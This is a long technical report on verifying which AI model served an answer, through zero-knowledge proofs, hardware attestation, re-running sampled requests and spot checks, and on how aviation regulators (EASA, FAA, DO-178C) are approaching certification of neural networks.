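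Splitting the proof is a promising way to reduce proving time. zkComposer divides a model into groups of layers and proves them in parallel. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a prover can't change those numbers from one proof to the next. By splitting the input text as well, zkComposer cut zkGPT's proving time for GPT-2 by a factor of up to 6.84. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work by operation and builds proofs from reusable parts, so engineers shouldn't need to design a new proof system for each architecture.

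The results for Attestable need more caution because the company hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable's announcement gives neither the total proving time nor the memory required, and makes conflicting statements about whether the model runs on integers or floating-point numbers.

### The wait for a 500-token answer

At DeepProve's rate of 86 tokens a minute, proving a 500-token answer from Gemma 3 takes 5 minutes and 49 seconds. The customer can then check the proof in under four seconds. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot to answer, but the proving time would hardly matter for a loan decision sent by letter.

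Solberg measured both proving and ordinary serving on the same type of GPU. With one customer at a time, a 512-token answer to a 4,096-token prompt takes about 20 seconds. At Sable's usual rate, the proof would take about 104 seconds, or five times as long. This ratio understates the relative overhead of proving, because a GPU that serves one customer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. When 32 customers share the GPU, each answer accounts for only about 2.4 seconds of GPU time, and the proof takes more than 40 times as long.

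Solberg's own estimate is 41 to 50 times the computing time. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens, on top of the cost of the answer. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times in most conditions and 94 times at the heaviest load. Those ratios compare proving with processing a prompt, which uses a GPU more efficiently than generating text.

High throughput doesn't guarantee a short wait. FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, and at 110 tokens a second the batch takes nearly four minutes. A provider could send the answer immediately and the proof later, if the customer can accept the risk of acting on the answer before checking the proof.

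The models in these experiments are now much closer in size to those that companies use. Kimi K2, a large open model, has roughly a trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 32 billion (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Kimi K2 is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2, but only 2.5 times the size of the model that FlashProve handled. Text length is a tighter limit than model size. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384, whereas Gemma 4 can read about 256,000.

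### The model served and the model proved

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of a model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version. The two versions often produce different words. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports a test in which none of 192 ordinary replies from the floating-point model matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

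On one set of texts, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. An honest provider that served the usual model would therefore fail the strict check almost every time. FlashProve also has a looser policy that allows such differences, but it gives the customer weaker evidence.

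The provider could serve the integer version instead. Solberg built a serving program that does this, and with 32 customers it generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. The integer Qwen2.5-32B predicts ordinary text somewhat worse than the original, with 8.3% higher perplexity. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Many customers would accept that, but somebody has to repeat any safety tests on the integer version, because the proof applies to that version.

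*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of the computation and proves only randomly chosen pieces of it, each checked to within a rounding tolerance. If half of the work is wrong, one random sample misses the fault half the time, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability must be this small because a dishonest provider could try up to 2⁶⁴ times and submit only the attempt that passes.

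At Song's default threshold, a provider can skip almost half of the work in every reply and still pass. Song chose this default to catch wholesale substitution, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the work wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 105 to 691 for each type of check, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

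Proofs can also reveal details of a secret model. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights. They are also 106 to 477 mebibytes each, so they suit an auditor of an open model better than a paying customer of a closed one. FlashProve hides the weights and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes each, but it reveals the architecture. The time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

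Even a valid FlashProve proof leaves some room for manipulation. Solberg notes that it doesn't check random sampling and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. The software could also be a weak point, because Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean but only tested the fast checker, which is ordinary C++ code. Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the program.

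### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference doesn't show where the weights came from. A proof of training would have to connect the final weights to a committed dataset, starting point and procedure, through every step of the run. Each step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and the weight update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised and depends on everything earlier in the run.

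Researchers have managed to prove training for small networks. *zkDL*, a system described in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proves each update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Existing systems can handle models with up to about 13 billion parameters, but at that size they prove only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

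Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers of the largest models would accept an overhead only in single-digit percentages. They propose to reach it by proving a sample of the steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the architecture.
2. During training, its computers publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device under the auditor's control records the traffic between them.
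3. The auditor picks steps to examine. The developer runs those steps again and proves that the results match both the hashes and the recorded traffic.

The recording device is essential because, without an independent record, a developer could invent a consistent history for a training run that never took place. The proof also has to cover the floating-point operations the GPUs performed, since an integer substitute would describe a different run.

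Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of $2 million to $10 million for a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce each step exactly. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. Nobody has built the system yet, and the team expects a working prototype to take about three years.

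The first version of the proposal wouldn't cover reinforcement learning after the main training run, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick are all mixture-of-experts models, so it would miss several large open models that a regulator might want to examine.

### Whether the model is any good

As with the bank's biased loan model, a proof of inference can be valid no matter how bad the model is, so a customer who cares about accuracy needs other evidence.

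*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. The auditor first decides how to calculate the score, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. Finally, the developer runs the test and proves the result. The score could measure general accuracy, a difference between two groups of people, or how reliably the model refuses harmful requests.

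Proving a model's test score takes much less work than proving its training run, because the work doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds to prove the main operations and under half a second to check the proof. At that speed, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU, and a complete proof would take longer. The proof would cover only the test score and wouldn't guarantee how the model handles the next request.

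## Cheaper evidence about which model ran

A buyer who finds a full proof of inference too slow or too expensive can instead trust a chip maker or an auditor, or accept a check that has a good chance of catching cheating.

### A signature from the chip

Attestation depends on a processor that can shield a program from the owner of the machine. With Intel's version, TDX, the model server runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the cloud company's administrators can't read or alter it. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the shield to the GPUs and the links between them. The customer gets her evidence in four steps:

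1. At launch, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the virtual machine. The GPU produces a report of its own.
2. Each chip signs its report with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one she expects.
4. She encrypts her request with a key that exists only inside that virtual machine. Without this step, the provider could show her the report from one machine and answer from another.

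The hash covers the software, but the weights usually load later from a disk, so the software has to check them against a fixed checksum. Otherwise, the signature would be valid whichever model was loaded. Someone also has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the expected hash, which most customers will leave to an auditor.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 chip of less than 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) puts the loss of throughput at 4–8%. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports about 21% more latency for a model with 7 billion parameters and 27–30% more for one with 30 billion.

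Differences in set-up may explain much of this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 and traced much of the slowdown to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. Sending one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 in normal mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, each step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the program bundled the commands into one, confidential mode was 4% slower. Standard serving software lost 30–40% of its speed, while a tuned set-up lost 1–3%, even with a 229-billion-parameter model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but they compared the two modes on the same machine with the same disks.

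Very large models are still a problem. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a trillion-parameter model fits at 8 bits per parameter but not at 16. Asad and Grunseid did not measure confidential traffic between servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that FAR.AI co-hosted, describes current implementations as typically unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes.

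The customer has to trust the chip makers' designs and firmware, and trust them to protect the signing keys. Researchers have also published physical attacks on such hardware, which matters because the provider often controls the building where the machine is kept.

Attestation is the most commercially developed method in this section. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with GPUs, and Google has used attestation in its own Private AI Compute service since November 2025, according to noze. EQTY Lab (2025) announced a product on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that Accenture would test for public-sector clients. Much of the demand, however, seems to be for secrecy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, presents the technique as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A buyer who wants to know which model ran should therefore ask whether the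 provider publishes the expected hashes.

### Running requests again

An auditor with a copy of the model can run the same input through it and compare the results. Song points out that this requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. The method suits open models, or closed ones whose provider gives an auditor access.

An exact comparison of outputs often fails even when everyone is honest, because rounding differences between chips, software or batch sizes occasionally change which of two likely words the model produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same input to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different outputs. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size alone altered between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens, depending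 on the model and the task. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would match in full only about 8% of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab has written GPU code that gives the same result at every batch size, but it reduces throughput by about 20%. The auditor would still need the same kind of chip and the same software as the provider.

Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. Most serving software picks each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the auditor share a seed, they add the same noise. Suppose the auditor's two highest totals are 8.32 and 8.30, and the provider returned the second token. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. If the provider had returned a token totaling 5.10, the gap of 3.22 would suggest a different model or setting. The auditor averages the gaps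 over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the range of normal results was wider. With one Qwen model, this made it difficult to detect an increase in temperature, which controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.1.

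Customers can already check open models in this way without the provider's help. They set the temperature to zero, so they don't need a seed, and replay the answers on a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They also cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Either fraud or a software bug can cause a low score, and the customer would want to know about both.

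### How many requests to check

Suppose that a provider swaps the model on a fraction p of requests, and the customer checks n requests at random. Each check lands on an honest answer with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one swap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the provider swaps the model on 1% of requests and the customer checks 300, the chance that at least one check covers a swapped request is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million requests as for thirty thousand. At thirty thousand, the customer re-runs 1% of the traffic. This probably adds less than 1% to the computing, because a model often processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one.

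Rarer cheating takes many more checks to catch. If the provider swaps the model on one request in a thousand, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a swap. If checks detect only half of the swaps they test, the chance in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. False alarms add up in the same way. A test that wrongly flags one honest answer in a thousand has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of 300 honest answers, so the auditor needs a second test before accusing the provider.

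The provider must not know which requests the customer will check until it has answered them, or it could run the promised model only on those. Sampling also protects customers as a group more than it protects individuals. A regulator could use it to catch a bank that sometimes switches to a biased model, but a rejected applicant wouldn't learn which model assessed her application unless it was in the sample.

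### A random path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling inside a single answer. The provider has already published a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it also commits to the trace, a list of every value the neurons produced. The customer then picks a random output neuron. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them, and the customer redoes the calculation. She then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until she reaches the input.

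The toy network from the first section shows how a path can miss a false value. At the input (1, 1), the true values are z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 2 and z₄ = 0, which give y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄ = −4. A cheat who wants y₂ to be −6 can claim that z₃ is 3, since −2 × 3 − 0 = −6. The customer catches the lie if her path continues to z₃, where she finds that ReLU(2 + 3 × 0) is 2, but she finds nothing wrong if it continues to z₄.

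In a layer of N neurons, a single path has at most a 1/N chance of catching one false value. Llama-2-7B passes 4,096 values from block to block, so the chance can be as low as 1 in 4,096. By the formula above, the customer would then need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the false value.

A provider that runs a different model should be much easier to catch, because that model's values differ from the committed model's in many places. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has very similar weights, and found measurable differences on every path they sampled. They also tried to forge traces by optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Their main language-model test also didn't include a compressed copy of the same model. Running one is a likely way to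 cheat, and it would probably leave smaller differences, closer to those from ordinary rounding.

The method adds very little computation. Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. The customer downloads about 3.4 megabytes and checks them in 12 milliseconds. But every check reveals some weights and intermediate values, so the method is poorly suited to closed models.

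Anchuri and colleagues' method can also settle arbitrary disputes between two providers, as long as at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the customer finds the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the part of the computation left to search, which takes at most 30 rounds for a billion steps. She then checks that step herself.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a compromise between a spot check and a full proof, in which the provider proves only a random selection of layers. Its prototype doesn't hide the weights either. It also used test parameters. Whoever generated them might know a secret that undermines the proofs, so a real service would need a more careful set-up.

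### Test tokens in a hidden prompt

Private inference lets a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read, for example by splitting the prompt among several computers so that none receives all of it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to test the provider.

The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions in her prompt. The attention mask controls which tokens can influence each other, and she sets it so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't interact. The provider returns the model's scores at every position, and the customer compares the test tokens' scores with a table that a trusted party calculated beforehand.

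The scores work well for identifying which model ran. In honest runs with different batch sizes, they differed from the reference by at most 10.9 in total. One step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit compression by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

A provider could try to process only the three test tokens, but in a 100-token prompt it would have to guess their positions from 176,851 possibilities. If it processed a random half of the tokens, it would include all three about one time in eight, and it would face a new test with every token it generated. Leaving out a single token would succeed 97% of the time but save almost no computation.

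The check's three extra tokens add only 3% to the work on a 100-token prompt, but the private inference itself is slow. On one pass of Llama-2-7B, a variant of the protocol was about 15 times as fast as the zero-knowledge proof that Pal and colleagues compared it with. They describe such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so the private version is presumably still hundreds of times slower. The check therefore adds little work only for a customer who already uses private inference, and it works only for models with public weights.

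*Maverick* (2026) may be more practical for customers who can do some of the work themselves. The provider carries out the model's linear operations, mainly large matrix multiplications, and the customer's computer checks the results. Without privacy protection, a laptop could use the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7–15 tokens per second and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU could use it at 24–33, which is fast enough for a chat.

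### What a buyer can choose today

Buyers of closed models have the fewest options. Attestation is the only cheap option that keeps the weights secret from everyone outside the provider, though re-running works if the provider gives an auditor access. A full proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it is not yet a normal commercial service. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial products. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze.

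| Method | Extra cost | Delay | Are the weights secret? | What the buyer must trust | Commercial use, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 1–3% if tuned, up to about 40% if not | Small | Yes | The chip makers, their keys and the machine's physical security | Google's Private AI Compute and rented confidential GPUs |
| Re-running a sample | About 1% to check one request in a hundred | The check follows the answer | Not from the auditor | The auditor and the random choice of requests | Spot checks of companies that serve open models |
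| Random path | 5.8 ms to commit to a trace of a 7-billion-parameter model | Milliseconds | No | That a cheat swaps the whole model and can't forge a trace | Research only |
| Hidden test tokens | Three tokens, plus the cost of private inference | That of private inference | No | The maker of the reference table and the privacy method | Research only |
| Full proof (FlashProve) | 72–94 times the GPU time | Nearly four minutes for a batch of 24 | Yes, but not the architecture | The cryptography and the checker's code | Prototype only |

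## Getting a neural network approved for use in aircraft

Aviation has a clearer process for getting a mathematical proof accepted by regulators than most industries do. Under DO-333, a proof can already replace some reviews and tests of ordinary software, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has worked with a supplier to try out proofs about neural networks. But the authorities are starting with functions whose failure would do little harm, where test results can be enough. There is no agreed process yet for approving functions whose failure would be more dangerous, where a proof would add the most.

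### How DO-178C treats ordinary software

Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misled the crew. The worst outcome sets the assurance level, which determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
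| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, showing that it can change the decision it belongs to |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set share of the code |
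| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Two kinds of objective, traceability and structural coverage, cause trouble for neural networks. Traceability requires a link from each requirement to the code that implements it, and from all code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code runs when the developer tests the requirements.

Suppose a warning lamp must light when the fuel falls below 500 kilograms. The developer tests the software at 499 and 501 kilograms, and it passes. The coverage tool then flags a line of code that never ran. That line switches the lamp off whenever the landing gear is down. The developer has to find out whether a requirement is missing or a programmer added something nobody asked for.

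Aviation relies on this kind of evidence because testing alone would take too long. Under the rules for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three billion test hours without a failure, according to the formula for spot checks in the previous section.

### One test covers the whole network

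The code of a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every input runs all of them. In the toy network from the first section, a programmer could write ReLU as one function with a single decision, whether the number is positive. At the input (1, 1), the function receives 2 when it computes z₁ and −2 when it computes z₄. One test therefore runs every line and takes both sides of the decision, which meets even the level A criterion, although it shows the tester only what the network does at one point.

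*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, confirms that a single test case can give a network 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. The warning lamp's fault was in a line that the tests had missed, but a network's unwanted behaviour comes from its weights, which are always in use.

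A neural network's weights also can't be traced to requirements. The toy network computes z₃ from z₁ + 3z₂, and the 3 doesn't come from any requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks because nobody chose the weights or the lines of code to meet a requirement.

### Learning assurance

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describe the W-shaped process. In outline, a developer goes through these steps:

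1. Write the requirements for the network and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model.
4. Verify the trained model.
5. Turn it into software for the aircraft's computer, and show that it still behaves in the same way.
6. Have someone independent review the data and the training, then test the result against the original requirements.

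EASA calls the resulting evidence learning assurance. It should give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements on both familiar and new inputs.

A neural network verifier is most useful in step 4, where Cofer lists three properties to show: generalisation, for inputs that are within the operational design domain but between the training examples; stability, for small changes around the training examples; and robustness, for inputs near the edge of the domain. These terms can mislead people from verification research, because what they call local robustness is what Cofer calls stability. A team that offers an assessor a "robustness proof" should check that the assessor uses the term in the same sense.

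### Proofs about worn bearings

EASA and Collins tried formal methods on a real network in a project called ForMuLA and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates how much useful life remains in the mechanical bearings of airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so the network doesn't control anything in flight.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) turns the requirements for a neural network estimator into properties such as stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity here concerns how a wear indicator changes over a window of time, because the network takes recent history as input and a single reading would provide little information.

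They wanted these properties to hold for every possible history, but to use existing verifiers efficiently, they checked local versions around the points of the test dataset. They combined bounds, which can prove a property, with simulation, which searches for counterexamples. As with the Airbus stress networks, the proofs cover only inputs close to the recorded ones. They left the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global ones for later work.

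EASA's summary of the project concludes that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It names scalability as the main challenge, especially for models with many inputs, and the contest results show that this is still a problem.

Cofer also describes how he, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They found that the network always turns away, as it should, when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but that it fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Structural coverage is supposed to expose this kind of unintended behaviour, but it can't do so in a neural network.

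For a flight demonstration, Collins and its partners paired a neural planner with a backup planner and a monitor. The monitor predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and can switch to the backup. The team tested it with a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor could prevent an accident that nobody had foreseen during verification, but it may not make approval much easier. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

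### The data behind the proofs

How much proofs around test points reveal depends on which points were chosen, so an assessor also has to judge the data. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods the consortium tested could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. The methods worked to some extent on tables and images but gave no helpful results on numerical representations of speech. Experts still had to interpret the results of every method carefully.

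EASA also wants developers to give quantifiable bounds on generalisation. For example, a developer might state that a network's error on new inputs exceeds its error on the training data by at most one percentage point. The MLEAP team warns that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network with a better bound may do worse on new inputs. A developer could satisfy the wording of EASA's objective with such a bound and mislead the assessor.

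MLEAP's three test cases also show that aviation's requirements rarely take the form a verifier needs, which is a property that should hold over a whole range of inputs. One system transcribes air traffic control instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong. Another detects damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. A team can check these statistical targets by measuring performance on good data. Only the third system, a version of ACAS Xu, lends itself to the kind of property a verifier can check.

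### Europe writes the rules first

EASA has published general guidance before approving its first products. The guidance uses AI levels to measure autonomy, and these are separate from assurance levels A to E. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it cooperates with one, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance levels A or B.

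On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at AI levels 1 and 2. The rules also respond to a requirement of the EU AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

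In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which has provided guidance ahead of the rules. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and the consultation ran until 12 August. The Boeing collision-avoidance work involved reinforcement learning, so this issue brings such networks closer to being covered by the guidance, but no closer to approval.

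Formal methods have a modest place in this framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among several emerging techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance, along with monitors that run during flight and automatically generated test data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the evidence it expects under AI assurance. The summary includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on data, but does not mention proofs. A team that wants credit for a proof should therefore raise it with EASA early. Until the rules are final, EASA settles such questions project by project, in documents called special conditions and certification review items.

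Approvals have taken longer than EASA and industry hoped. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, spoke of possibly certifying an AI-based traffic-detection system early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent results, but no approved product. This is weak evidence that no product had been approved, since the list covers EASA's own publications and activities, but EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval.

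### A standard seven years in the making

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard that should do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, because the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are developing it together. Its publication date has moved several times:

- In 2019, the two bodies created a joint committee, which published a statement of concerns about existing standards in April 2021.
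- In April 2025, the first SAE ballot on a draft closed with about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication.
- In June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026.
- In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

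The worked examples have been delayed further. The committee planned to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a date of June 2027. A company that starts work as soon as the standard appears may have to interpret it without the examples for six months.

The first issue of the standard will cover only levels C and D, and only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. If the safety assessment results in level A or B, the developer can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

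SAE International and EUROCAE also describe the draft's approach as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with reaching performance thresholds. Test results fit this approach well. A proof that an output never leaves a safe range could still support a requirement, but it would not replace performance measurements.

### America starts with applications

The FAA, the US aviation authority, prefers to learn from individual products. An applicant uses the existing rules as far as they work. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method and record it in an issue paper. General standards can follow once the FAA has seen several cases.

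The two authorities have different objections to the draft standard. EASA worries mainly about timing, because it needs the standard to support its rules. It also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, address the whole development process, and draw on broad industry experience.

The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on evaluating the finished one. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. The last column below is an estimate of what a neural network verifier could contribute.

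| Characteristic | What it measures | Use of a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | None, since testing gives the answer |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Can bound the output over a stated range |
| Expected error | Average error to expect in use | Little, since the question is statistical |
| Level of confidence | How good an output is likely to be | Little, for the same reason |
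| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input does | Can prove a limit directly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | None |

A proof suits the FAA's approach better than a process standard does, because it concerns the finished network and holds no matter how the developer trained it. But it would support only two of the six characteristics. A 2024 NASA report lists formal methods as possible evidence for learned components but does not specify how much evidence a component of a given criticality needs, so applicants still have to settle that with the authority.

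Without a common approach, a manufacturer may have to produce one set of evidence for Europe and another for the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that this could make some products too expensive to develop. They recommend joint pilot projects and more use of the existing agreement under which the European and US authorities recognise each other's findings.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

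Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for an aircraft to fly at, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. An ordinary algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose a function at level D so that the company and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs for approval without putting a flight at much risk.

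Collins began by giving the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how Collins can show that the function complies, and recorded this means of compliance in an issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The issue paper doesn't by itself approve any equipment.

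Bezzecchi and colleagues don't list a formal proof among the evidence, and Collins would hardly have needed one at level D. DO-178C treats level D software almost as a black box. The developer tests it against its requirements but doesn't have to measure structural coverage or, as Cofer notes, address unintended functions. The coverage problem that makes networks awkward at higher levels therefore doesn't arise. The example is encouraging for a company with another advisory function, but it sets no precedent for replacing coverage with a proof.

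A proof might not have been the cheapest safeguard. If Collins wanted to guarantee that the function never suggests an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, a verifier could try to prove this for every input in the domain. But a few lines of ordinary code could discard any suggestion above the ceiling, and DO-178C already covers how to approve such code.

### Small networks at higher levels

Cofer also proposes a route for more critical functions, up to level A, if the network is simple. The network would take a small number of sensor readings, each with a minimum and a maximum, and no images. The developer would go through the full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, traditional mathematics, or extremely dense training and test data. A proof would serve the same purpose as structural coverage does for ordinary software.

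Dense testing can compete with a verifier on networks with few inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs and the developer rounds each to one of 100 values before the network sees it. That leaves 100⁵, or ten billion, possible inputs, which a computer can run in under three hours at a million per second. Since the network can't receive any other input, testing them all amounts to a proof. If the computer matches the aircraft's arithmetic bit for bit, as Airbus Helicopters tried to do for its weight estimator, the result also covers rounding errors.

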